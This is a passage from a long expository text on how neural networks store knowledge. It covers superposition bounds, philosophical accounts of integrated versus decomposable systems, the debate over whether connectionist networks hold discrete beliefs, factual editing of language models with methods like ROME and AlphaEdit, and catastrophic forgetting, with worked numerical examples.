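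For the upper bound, if every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features add up to an error of at most ε. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by at most about √(log n / d), so a width of order k² log n is enough. The lower bound is harder to prove because the direction that reads a feature need not be the direction that represents it. (The corrected four-weight matrix also uses different directions for reading and representing.) Garg and colleagues show that if the layer is too narrow, any large group of features contains a pair that interferes. By counting such pairs, they find a readout that responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these push it the same way, so an input that activates only k features from that group exceeds the error limit.

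A decoder that searches for a sparse solution does much better. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce h, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, guarantee that this works when the width is of order k log(n/k).

Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a constant and a ReLU to a linear decoder barely helps in the worst case. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU did well on average but failed whenever both features were present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same contrast at larger scale for the easier task of identifying which features are active without recovering their values. When the directions are well spread, a ReLU decoder can handle nearly all random sets of up to about d/log n active features, but it is guaranteed to handle every set only up to a size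 of about √d.

Even a purely linear decoder looks better on typical inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixed one set of k active features and drew the directions at random. Much of the positive and negative interference then cancels, so the total grows with the square root of k instead of k. A width of order k log n is enough for the decoder to succeed with high probability.

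| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Order of width for k active features out of n |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every set | k² log n is enough, and nearly necessary |
| Linear, with random directions | A given set, with high probability | k log n is enough |
| ReLU, identifying active features only | Nearly all random sets | k log n is enough |
| Sparse search | Every set | k log(n/k) is enough |

The difference is large. For a million features with ten active at once, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the random construction from Garg and colleagues needs about 26,000 dimensions to cover every set of active features. Vompa's formula, without noise, gives about 1,500 for a given set. With a hundred active features, the random construction needs 2.6 million dimensions, which is more than the number of features, and Vompa's formula gives about 15,000. A language model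 with a few thousand dimensions per token could therefore read many overlapping features linearly if its inputs behave like random draws. They may not, because related features tend to occur together. This can make interference accumulate, though a trained network can also arrange its directions so that related features reinforce each other.

### Either one without the other

A learned association stored in the weights can disturb any recall whose cue resembles its own, whereas a feature in an activation vector is a property of the current input and interferes only with other features present at the same time.

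Hopfield's network, where stored states share weights, fails once it holds more than about 0.15N states. In a layer where features share activations, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the width if the number active at once stays fixed. These totals are not directly comparable, because a stored state is an arbitrary pattern of N values, while a feature is a single number.

Weights and activations also have to be read in different ways. To recover an association from the weights, you supply its cue and run the network, so you would need to know every cue to recover everything the weights contain. An activation vector can hold several features together, and a suitable decoder recovers them all at once. A linear decoder can perform poorly even when a feature is present, as with two features in one dimension.

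The four-weight matrix for perpendicular inputs has superposed weights without superposed features. Suppose its first input unit represents how much warmer than average a day is, and its second how much brighter. With two features and two dimensions, each feature has its own unit. But each of the four weights combines contributions from both associations. Setting the weight of 2.2 to zero changes the first element of the output for both inputs, from 2 to 0.24 for one and from −1 to 0.32 for the other.

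The network with two features in one dimension is the reverse case. It has four weights, two for each feature: one adds the feature to the shared number, and the other reads it back at the output. The features overlap completely in the activation but share no weights. Removing the two weights for f₂ improves the output for f₁, because f₂ can no longer cancel f₁ out.

In larger networks the two kinds of superposition will often occur together. When several features use the same hidden unit, a weight leading out of that unit transmits all of them, and later layers have to compute with the mixture. But finding one kind does not prove that the other is present. Even if a sparse autoencoder separated every feature in a model's activations, the weights behind them might not be separable. Similarly, a failure to find separate weights for two facts would not show that their features overlap.

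## What makes a system integrated

Superposition concerns where a network stores what it has learned, but whether the network is an integrated system depends on how its parts work together while it runs. Philosophers of science developed the vocabulary for describing this with cells and brains in mind. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) examines how biologists and psychologists come to explain complex systems, and defines its main categories in the opening chapters.

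### Dividing up a system

A mechanistic explanation shows how a system's behaviour results from what its parts do and how they fit together. Decomposition divides the system's activity into simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to a part. Both begin as guesses. Researchers assume that there are only a few operations and that these interact very little, then judge how realistic those assumptions were by how well the resulting model predicts the system's behaviour.

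Direct localization, the simplest hypothesis, attributes a whole ability to one part of a system, as in the claim that the rear lobes of the brain are responsible for vision. Such claims rarely hold up. Complex localization attributes the ability to several parts, each with its own operation, on the assumption that linear interactions between them explain the rest.

Bechtel and Richardson write that a part, or "functional unit", "may be distributed spatially within the system". Researchers can sometimes show that such a unit exists by selectively blocking it, without knowing where all of it is. So an item spread over many weights may still be localized in them, as when a thousand scattered weights do one job and nothing else.

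When researchers fail to localize a function in the parts they proposed, the system may have different distinct parts, or it may not divide well into parts at all. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart in neural networks because the individual units are easy to see but may be the wrong parts to study.

### Aggregative, component and integrated systems

An aggregative system's behaviour is in effect the sum of what its parts do. The philosopher William Wimsatt gave four conditions for this, and the weight of a pile of bricks meets all of them. The weight stays the same if you swap one brick for another like it, or if you split the pile and put it back together in a different arrangement. Adding bricks changes the amount of weight but not the kind of property. And no brick makes another brick heavier or lighter. Bechtel and Richardson emphasize this last condition, the absence of interaction,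 and think the others generally hold when it does, given a suitable division into parts. The retina doesn't meet this condition, because an active neuron there reduces the activity of its neighbours, so each neuron is less active than its own stimulation would predict.

Few interesting systems are aggregative, and Bechtel and Richardson distinguish two kinds of system in which organization matters. In a component system, the whole depends critically on its organization, but each part's behaviour is determined mostly by its own make-up, so researchers can study the part alone. In an integrated system, the organization of the whole also helps determine what each part does.

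Component systems are nearly decomposable, a term from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) wrote that each subsystem of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way, for example through their averages. His example is a building with perfect outside insulation, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out.

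The mathematics is easy to follow in a smaller building with two rooms, A and B, of two cubicles each. Let heat flow at a rate of 100 per degree between cubicles in the same room, and at a rate of c per degree between each cubicle and its counterpart in the other room. The temperature of the first cubicle then follows

dA₁/dt = 100(A₂ − A₁) + c(B₁ − A₁)

and the other three cubicles have equations of the same form. Adding and subtracting them shows that the gap between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks at rate 2c, while the gaps within rooms shrink at a rate between 200 and 200 + 2c. If c is 1, the gaps within rooms halve about a hundred times before the gap between rooms halves once. One thermometer per room is soon enough to predict everything. If c is 100, the gap between rooms closes as fast as some of the gaps within them. The first cubicle in A is now as closely tied to its neighbour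 in B as to its own room-mate, and "room" is no longer a useful unit.

Near decomposability comes in degrees. Wimsatt suggested measuring it by comparing the strength of interactions within subsystems with the strength of those between them. Bechtel and Richardson treat such a measure as an estimate of the error that comes from studying the parts separately. Integrated systems, which they call minimally decomposable, are at the low end of the scale.

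Simon had to relax his definition for economies, where most prices depend on a few others but consumption has strong links to nearly every industry. Transformers pose a similar difficulty because, for each token, every block reads from and adds to the same vector.

Fermentation is one of Bechtel and Richardson's biological examples. Yeast turns sugar into alcohol through a chain of reactions, each with its own enzyme. Early models treated the chain as a straight sequence, but the final reaction restores a coenzyme (a small helper molecule) that an earlier reaction uses up. If the final reaction stops, the earlier one soon runs out of coenzyme and stops too, so neither works as a self-contained stage.

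Even so, the enzyme for the early reaction will catalyse it in a test tube if someone supplies the coenzyme. The rest of the cell determines when the enzyme acts and how fast, but not which reaction it catalyses. "What a part does" can mean what it is able to do or what it contributes to the working system. A system may look much more integrated if the phrase is used in the second sense.

### Feedback, and networks that may not divide at all

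Bechtel (1997) describes the categories a little differently in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, where complex localization assumes that processing runs forward from one part to the next, and researchers arrive at an integrated system when they discover feedback. In the 1993 book, feedback is only one example of how organization can determine what the parts do.

The difference matters because many neural networks have no feedback. In the past-tense model, activity runs only from input to output. In a transformer, no later layer can change an earlier one while the network processes a given text, although each token it writes is fed back in as input. Back-propagation sends error signals backward, but only during training. If integration requires feedback among the parts, these networks are not integrated while they process an input, however thoroughly their knowledge is superposed.

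On the 1993 definition, a network without feedback could be integrated. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs and outputs only the amount above 4, and one part of the network sends it 2. If another part sends 3, the output is 1, and without the 2 it would be 0. If the other part sends 5, the output is 3, and without the 2 it would be 1. If the other part sends nothing, the output is 0 with or without the 2. So the same signal adds 1, 2 or nothing to the output, depending on what the rest of the network is doing.

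The 1993 definition is more useful for networks, but it must be applied with care. Nearly every network has thresholds or something like them, so if any dependence of this kind were enough, nearly every network would be integrated and the word would be uninformative. Bechtel and Richardson require the organization to be *significantly* involved in determining what the parts do, but they give no figure for how much is significant.

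It is also unclear whether they meant the category to include neural networks. *Discovering Complexity* covers integrated mechanisms in chapter 7 and interconnected networks in chapter 9, in a separate part of the book called "Emergent Mechanism". Chapter 2 allows for systems that are "only minimally decomposable or not decomposable at all", which are two different cases. An integrated system has parts with functions, even though the whole helps to determine those functions, whereas the search for such functions fails in a system that is not decomposable at all.

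The placement of chapter 9 suggests that networks go beyond integrated systems. So does the book's account of systems that do not appear decomposable. Bechtel and Richardson explain these systems through interactions among simple components, without giving each component its own function. This fits a network whose units only add and apply a threshold. In their introduction to the 2010 edition, they are more tentative and mention complex networks as cases where decomposability may not hold. The boundary between integrated systems and networks may not be sharp. *Emergence as a Construct* cites the 1993 book for the view that appeals to emergence lie on a continuum, with no single jump from part to whole.

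The claim that neural networks are integrated systems applies Bechtel and Richardson's definition to a case they seem to have treated separately. The claim would be false if a network were a component system, whose parts have stable functions of their own, or if its parts had no functions at all.

### Why superposition and integration come apart

The linear associator superposes all its associations in the same weights, but its output is just the sum of what each association contributes. If we treat the associations as the system's parts, instead of the weights, the parts interfere when their inputs overlap, because the cue for one also produces some output from the others.

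The associations do not interact in Wimsatt's sense, however, because each contributes exactly what it would contribute alone. If you add more associations, or split them into groups and recombine them, the output is still a sum of their contributions. Divided into associations, the associator looks aggregative, which is close to the opposite of integrated.

Learning by error correction complicates this, because each association's share of the weights then depends on the others, so the whole does help to determine the part. But once training ends, the network again adds up its shares, and each share's contribution to the response to a given cue no longer depends on the others. Bechtel and Richardson's definition is about how the parts of a system function, so one stored item's influence on another during training does not by itself make the trained network integrated.

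A system can also be integrated without superposition. In the interactive activation model of reading, every word has its own unit. Word units and the units for their letters excite each other, while word units inhibit one another. The activity of the unit for *blue* therefore depends on the activity of the units for *blur* and other similar words. The monkey visual system is a biological example of localized parts with heavy feedback. Bechtel cites a map of it with 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible, most of them running in both directions. Different regions still specialize in colour, shape or movement. This example is less clear than the reading model because each region may well superpose many representations internally.

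A Hopfield network has both properties, because its patterns share one set of weights and whether each neuron ends up on or off depends on all the others.

Superposition rules out only the simplest way of dividing a network, in which each stored item has its own units or weights. To conclude that a superposed network is integrated, you need the further premise that no plausible division, including into directions in activation space or scattered sets of weights, produces parts whose contributions stay much the same regardless of what the rest of the network is doing.

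Simon gave a general reason to expect complex systems to be nearly decomposable. He imagined two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces and loses little work at each interruption. The other has to fit all thousand pieces before anything holds together, and takes thousands of times longer to finish a watch. By analogy, complex systems should form more quickly from stable parts. Bechtel and Richardson reply that parts can specialize and become dependent on each other once they are together, so a system that began as separable need not stay that way. Neither argument fits neural networks very well, because training starts with all the connections in place and adjusts many of them at each step, rather than assembling a network from finished pieces.

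### The holist argument

Some philosophers argue that highly interactive systems cannot be explained through the functions of their parts. In 1995 Tim van Gelder illustrated this argument with James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward, and a linkage from them closes the steam valve slightly, which slows the engine. Van Gelder compared the governor with an imaginary computer that does the same job in steps, measuring the speed, working out a correction and moving the valve. The computer's task divides into operations that separate agents could carry out. In Watt's governor, speed, arm angle and valve opening influence one another continuously. If minds work like the governor, looking for their component operations may be a mistake.

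Bechtel replies that the governor has parts with quite different jobs. The valve controls the steam, and the arms turn the engine's speed into a position that can move the valve. Anyone explaining why the governor needs arms has to mention that job. He accepts that the parts' jobs do not match the computer's steps, and concludes that researchers should find out what the parts of a brain do instead of imposing a list of tasks made in advance. The same advice applies to neural networks, where researchers may be tempted to look only for operations that a programmer would have written.

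The reply is convincing for the governor but applies less easily to networks. A network's units are separate parts too, but "adds up its inputs and applies a threshold" describes nearly all of them, and that description doesn't explain how a network forms past tenses. The reply works for a network only if the network can be divided into parts with different functions that people can understand.

Bechtel cites a system in which training did produce a division of labour. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto combined three small networks with a fourth that determined which one responded to each input. The task was to identify either a letter or its location. During training, a network without hidden units came to handle the location task, and one with hidden units came to handle the identity task. The researchers had not assigned the tasks, but they had supplied the separate networks. The experiment shows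 that training can make use of modules, but not that an ordinary network will develop them.

The holist case in neuroscience relies on explanations that researchers already use. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) define mechanistic explanation by localization and decomposition, and argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both. These explanations depend on the pattern of connections across a whole network and on how its activity changes over time. Rathkopf makes a related argument about large interactive systems in general. For example, how fast a disease spreads depends on how tightly people's contacts cluster and how few steps separate any two people. These two measures can explain the speed without giving any individual a special function.

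What a part does can change with events outside it, the timing of its interactions, and the shape of the network around it. Holists conclude that a system with such parts cannot be decomposed. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston accepts most of the facts they cite but points out that their conclusion follows only if decomposition requires "atomism", the view that researchers can specify a part's function with little reference to the surrounding system and then explain the whole from these functions alone. Context-sensitivity refutes atomism, but researchers may still be able to say what each part contributes in a given context, even if it does something else in another.

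Silberstein objects that mechanists who stretch their view this far empty it of content and end up describing holism in different words. This is a serious objection, because if every input counts as a new context, "the part's function in this context" only records what happened. In *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, Burnston makes the disagreement easier to test by adding that a context-sensitive system is open to mechanistic explanation as long as researchers can discover the mechanisms by which it recognizes its context and reorganizes itself. For a neural network, researchers would need to find out how its activations register the context and how that changes what its parts do. The explanation would be most useful if a few contexts covered many inputs.

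By the 1993 definition, a system is integrated if a part's job changes substantially with the state of the rest of the system. Burnston argues that we can still explain such a system through its parts, but this does not make it a component system.

Bechtel later reached a similar view of the brain. In *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, he describes regions that specialize but whose operations vary substantially with their interactions. He relates this to small-world networks, which combine dense local clusters with a few long-range connections. The clusters let regions specialize, while the long-range connections let activity elsewhere modify what they do. Finding understandable parts in a neural network is therefore evidence that the network is at least partly decomposable, but it may still be integrated.

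### Three questions for a trained network

One test of integration is whether researchers can identify parts of the system that have their own functions. These parts might be units, directions in activation space or components of the weights. Researchers should be able to find them without tailoring each one to the answer it is meant to explain, and repeated attempts should find roughly the same parts.

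Whether a part's function is stable across contexts depends on both what activates the part and how it affects the rest of the network. A direction that activates for every date in a text has a stable trigger, but its effect may still depend on context if it helps with arithmetic in one passage and history in another.

How much do interactions matter? One way to measure this is to remove part P, then part Q, then both, and compare the effects on the output:

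interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing P − effect of removing Q

The interaction between two parts is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. It is zero if their contributions simply add up. Suppose a unit outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 4, and one part sends it 2 while another sends it 3. The output is 1, and removing either part or both lowers it by 1. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is as large in magnitude as the effect of removing either part.

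| Kind of system | Parts with jobs of their own | Function across contexts | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | Yes | Stable | Negligible |
| Component | Yes | Mostly stable | Important for the whole, but with little effect on what each part does |
| Integrated | Yes, though perhaps only visible in the working system | Changes with the rest of the system | Strong enough to alter what parts do |
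| Not decomposable | None | Cannot be tested | No meaningful parts to compare |

Whether a network counts as integrated depends on how researchers divide it into parts. In the associator, the associations have separate jobs, but the individual weights do not. Similarly, a network could look integrated when divided into units but nearly decomposable when divided into directions.

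## Whether stored beliefs can be told apart

Dividing a network into the items it has learned makes sense only if each item can be separated from the rest in some way. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that many networks do not allow this, and that if human memory works like these networks, nobody has beliefs. Philosophers call this conclusion eliminativism about belief, because it holds that beliefs, like witches and phlogiston, do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional claim and take no position on whether memory works this way.

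### The premises

The first premise is that people ordinarily treat a belief as a state that has a meaning, helps to cause other beliefs and actions, and is functionally discrete. Discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest, and that one belief can affect what a person thinks or does on an occasion when another has no effect. Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In a second example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. The butler tells him that he spent the evening at the hotel and came back on that train. Clouseau could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief he used.

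The claim that people can lose beliefs one at a time needs some qualification. Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that someone who forgets unplugging the phone also forgets having unplugged something, so people rarely lose just one belief.

The second premise concerns networks whose knowledge is spread widely over the weights, whose hidden units do not stand for anything recognizable, and whose designers offer them as theories of thought itself rather than as ways of implementing a more conventional theory. No part of such a network is the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues infer that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief helped produce a particular answer.

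Showing that a theory of belief is mistaken does not show that beliefs don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but there are still planets. Caloric, the fluid that older theories identified with heat, did disappear from physics. Ramsey and colleagues concede that no general rule separates the two kinds of case. They think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, because nothing in these networks resembles a belief.

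### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey and colleagues' demonstration network, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights. Eight input units code for an animal and eight for a property, so each proposition is a row of 16 ones and zeros. They trained the network by back-propagation on ten true propositions, such as *dogs have fur*, and six false ones, such as *cats have gills*. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for *cats have legs* and *cats have scales*, which were not in its training set.

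Network B was trained on the same propositions plus one more true one, *fish have eggs*. In a semantic network, where each proposition has its own node, adding one would leave the rest unchanged. But the two networks' weights differed throughout, and no part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues also concluded from this that countless networks could store *dogs have fur* and have nothing else in common that connectionist theory can describe. In that case, "believes that dogs have fur" would not pick out a class of systems that scientific laws could cover.

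Back-propagation normally starts from random weights, and two networks that learn the same sixteen propositions from different starting points end up with different weights. Ramsey and colleagues describe no control for this, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their two networks' weights comes from the seventeenth proposition.

Their input codes allow a more direct test. *Eggs* turns on two input units that no other property uses, so the weights leading out of those units have no effect on the other sixteen answers. By adjusting them, you could make the four hidden units respond to *fish have eggs* exactly as they respond to *fish have fleas*, which the network classes as false. Network B would then deny that fish have eggs and answer everything else in its training set as before. (Its answer to *dogs have eggs*, which it never learned, might change too.)

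*Dogs have fur* is harder to remove individually. Its code equals the code for *dogs have paws*, minus the code for *cats have paws*, plus the code for *cats have fur*, and the net inputs to the hidden units add up in the same way. Any change to the input weights that preserves the hidden units' responses to those three propositions must therefore also preserve their response to *dogs have fur*. Another change might alter the hidden units' responses but keep all the other answers correct. In this one small superposed network, only some items are easy to remove individually.

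### Replies and rejoinders

Ramsey and colleagues anticipate the objection that a network might have a discrete code that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admit that finding such a code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but leave it to critics to show that one is likely.

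Several critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activation over the hidden units. Each proposition produces its own pattern. But beliefs last, and a network has only one activation pattern at a time. You have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The philosopher Nicholas Shea later proposed that clusters of patterns carry the content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. This better explains what a network is representing now, but not how it holds thousands of beliefs that it isn't using.

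A network's disposition to produce a pattern lasts even when the pattern is absent, just as sugar stays soluble while it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues reply that dispositions are not discrete in the second sense. When the network responds to one proposition, they see no way to say whether its disposition to respond to another played a part, since the same weights underlie both.

This reply assumes that if a set of weights is active, everything stored in it is active. Forster and Saidel attacked that assumption in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* with a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network that can gain or lose a single representation. The four-weight associator with perpendicular cues shows how such a case is possible. The second association's share of the weights has rows (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.4, −1.8), so it contributes zero to the output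 when the first cue, (0.6, 0.8), arrives. All four weights are in use, but only the first association affects the output.

Defenders of the eliminativist argument answer that nothing in such a model is both truly distributed and truly discrete in its causal role. The associator partly supports them, since under the simple storage rule its associations act separately only when their cues are perpendicular. But even then the associations are superposed in every weight, so superposed storage alone does not rule out separate causal roles. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected items of stored information comes from superposition, not distribution.

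Egan objects that a belief could have effects even if no separate part of the network stores it. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia, for example, has a distinct role in molecular genetics, though the chemical structure that realizes it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. I find this convincing against the claim that distributed beliefs do nothing, but it doesn't explain how to determine which of two beliefs Clouseau used.

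Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief about the crash, but would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replied by returning to the Clouseau example. If Clouseau used the belief about the train, he might still have reached the same conclusion without it by remembering that the hotel was closed. Clark's test would then wrongly rule out the belief he used.

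In the same article, Stich stopped inferring that beliefs don't exist from the premise that the common-sense theory of them is mistaken. A theory of reference is needed to decide whether "belief" still refers to something if common sense is badly wrong about it, and Stich had come to think that such questions usually have no determinate answer. Clark later argued that the common-sense idea of belief includes no claims about people's inner workings, though he thought a believer must be conscious and able to recognize its own mistakes. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, doubted that his cat could recognize its own mistakes, and added that experiments are needed to find out what ordinary people assume about belief.

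### Changing one fact in a language model

Researchers can test the first aspect of discreteness on language models, which store large numbers of facts. The best-known methods are ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), both developed by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Both calculate a small change to feedforward weights directly, without retraining the model.

ROME treats one matrix W in a feedforward block as an associator. A vector k, called the key, represents the subject, say the Eiffel Tower. The matrix turns it into a value, Wk, which later layers use to produce facts about the tower. To move the tower to Rome, ROME first searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Rome". It then replaces the matrix with

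W′ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ, where u · k = 1

so that W′k is exactly v. Any other key k₂ now gives a value that differs from the old one by (u · k₂)(v − Wk). The choice of u therefore determines the side effects, and ROME chooses it to keep them small on average over a large sample of text.

The corrected four-weight matrix shows this effect. It gives (2, 1) for the key (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 3) for the key (1, 0). Suppose the first output should become (0, 1). With u = (0.6, 0.8), the edit achieves this but also changes the second output to (−2.2, 3). With u = (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to the second key, the edit changes only one weight, from 3.25 to 0.75, and leaves the second output unchanged. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, uses directions chosen in this second way to avoid disturbing all the knowledge it is meant to preserve. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit has to estimate these directions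 from a limited sample of keys, so its edits still cause some disturbance, which accumulates.

Meng and colleagues' original experiments mainly measured whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, whether it still did so when the question was reworded, and whether its answers about similar subjects stayed the same. Later researchers generally call these measures reliability, generalization and locality.

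### Where a fact seems to be, and where edits work

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit with a technique called causal tracing. The experimenter adds noise to the model's input for the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found almost no relationship between the layers where tracing locates a fact and the layers where editing it works best. If edits worked by changing a fact where it is stored, these layers should match. In the model GPT-J, tracing placed a substantial fraction of facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits worked well. An edit's success depended heavily on the choice of layer, but tracing was little help in choosing it.

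A likely reason is that tracing finds activations that carry the existing answer, while an edit only needs a place from which a new answer can override it. Since every block adds to the same vector, a large enough addition from one can outweigh what the others contribute. *Everything is Editable* (2024) found that MEMIT's success hardly depended on which group of five layers it changed, and concluded that models do not store knowledge locally. But if an edit can override a fact from many places, its success in all of them is poor evidence about where the fact was stored.

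An edit can show that a model can gain or lose one answer while its others stay the same. It doesn't show that the old fact had its own weights, or even that the old fact is gone. It also provides little evidence about the second side of discreteness, which concerns which stored belief the model used in a particular inference. Suppose a language model infers that the butler is lying, and still does so after the fact about the train is edited out. The model may have used the fact about the hotel all along, or it may have switched to it after the edit. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the activations during that inference or identify which components of the weights it relied on.

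### Related facts and repeated edits

Someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also change their belief about which country it is in. Researchers call a model's ability to make such related changes portability. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on new facts set in background stories, with questions that take several steps of reasoning. Training on stories worked better than training on isolated statements of the same facts in every comparison, and it did not lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This fits Egan's point that beliefs come in groups.

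Larger changes cause other problems. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how to implant facts with many parts. AlphaEdit could implant these facts only after the researchers split each description into single-sentence claims. Training on invented articles and textbooks could implant a whole description, but without precautions the model tended to mention the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

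Making many edits in turn is a stricter test of whether a model can gain facts one at a time. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME up to a hundred times to a model that fills in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. About 99 percent of the edits still held at the end, so later edits had hardly overwritten earlier ones. Generalization fell more, to 70 or 80 percent after ten edits, depending on how the researchers constructed the edit, and was at 84 or 89.5 percent after a hundred. Locality also dropped most within the first ten edits.

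Longer sequences of edits do more damage. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that earlier methods had deteriorated badly after 4,000 edits to two models with seven or eight billion weights, and the models' general abilities tended to decline. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one direction in the input to one direction in the output. In their account, general abilities depend closely on the strongest pieces, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. A method that protects those pieces preserved much more of the models' general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

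The same number of edits can do much less harm when a method calculates them together, so shared weights don't make this decline inevitable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that editing in one batch remains effective after 10,000 edits, while leading sequential methods do far worse. It also gives a sequential method that produces, at every step, exactly the same model as making all the edits so far in a single batch. The weights can evidently hold thousands of separate changes if the method accounts for earlier changes when it calculates each new one.

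## Forgetting caused by new learning

Long sequences of edits damage a language model because later changes disturb weights that earlier knowledge depends on. Connectionists found a similar problem in the late 1980s. When they trained a small network on one set of items and then on another, it often forgot the first almost completely. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named this catastrophic interference in 1989, and others call it catastrophic forgetting. It seems to offer a simple test for superposed storage, because if learning one thing makes a network forget another, the two presumably share weights.

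The same sharing lets a network generalize, so it does harm only when items with overlapping patterns need different answers.

### One step of learning

Suppose a network with two input units, one output unit and weights (0.6, 0.8) has already learned to output 1 for the input (0.6, 0.8). It then gets one step of error-correction training on a new item, with a learning rate η of 0.5. In both columns of the table, the output for the new item starts too high by 1.

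| | Overlapping inputs | Perpendicular inputs |
|---|---|---|
| New input | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Target for the new input | −0.4 | −1 |
| Output for the new input before the step | 0.6 | 0 |
| Weights after the step | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.2, 1.1) |
| Output for the new input after the step | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Output for the old input after the step | 0.7 | 1 |

The step halves the new item's error in both cases, but with overlapping inputs it also pulls the old output down from 1 to 0.7. In general,

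change in old output = η × (new item's error) × (x_new · x_old)

which here is 0.5 × (−1) × 0.6 = −0.3. The overlap in this formula is the one that produces crosstalk in the linear associator.

If training continues on the overlapping item alone, the weights end up at (−0.4, 0.8) and the old output falls to 0.4. The weights (−0.4, 1.55) would give the correct output for both items, but the network doesn't move towards them because the old item is no longer being trained, so its growing error doesn't affect the weights. Alternating between the two items would bring the network to those weights.

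In a network with hidden units, the change to a weight leading out of a hidden unit is proportional to that unit's activation, so forgetting at that stage depends on how much the hidden patterns for old and new items overlap. Learning also changes the weights into the hidden units, which can alter the hidden patterns for old items.

### Sums and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen's first network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and learned simple arithmetic. Each digit turned on three neighbouring units out of twelve, so digits that differ by one had two units in common. The network could learn all the additions when trained on them together. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it in stages, which is closer to how schools teach arithmetic. They started with the 17 sums that include a one, such as 1 + 6 and 8 + 1, until the network got them all right, and then moved on to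 the sums that include a two.

*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that the network's accuracy on the ones fell to 57 percent after one pass through the twos and 30 percent after two. A later review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), puts it at 20 percent within five passes, 1 percent after ten and zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, different learning rates, extra training on the ones and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

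Their second simulation can be compared with a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it by the time they stopped improving on the second. The network forgot almost all of the first list before it got a single item on the second list right, even though part of its input indicated which list to recall and so gave it the information to keep the lists apart.

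Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found similar results with networks that learn to reproduce their input as their output. Such a network is counted as recognizing an item if its copy is close. When items arrived in sequence, the networks rapidly forgot ones they had learned well. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from new ones did not improve steadily, as people's does, and sometimes got worse.

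*The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992) describes a small experiment of this kind in which the loss was severe. A network with five hidden units learned ten random patterns one after another, each until its output correlated with the pattern at above 0.99. Because all the numbers are positive, an untrained network's output would have an expected correlation of 0.863 with a random pattern. After the network had learned all ten patterns, its average correlation over 100 runs was lower than that.

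### Overlap among hidden patterns

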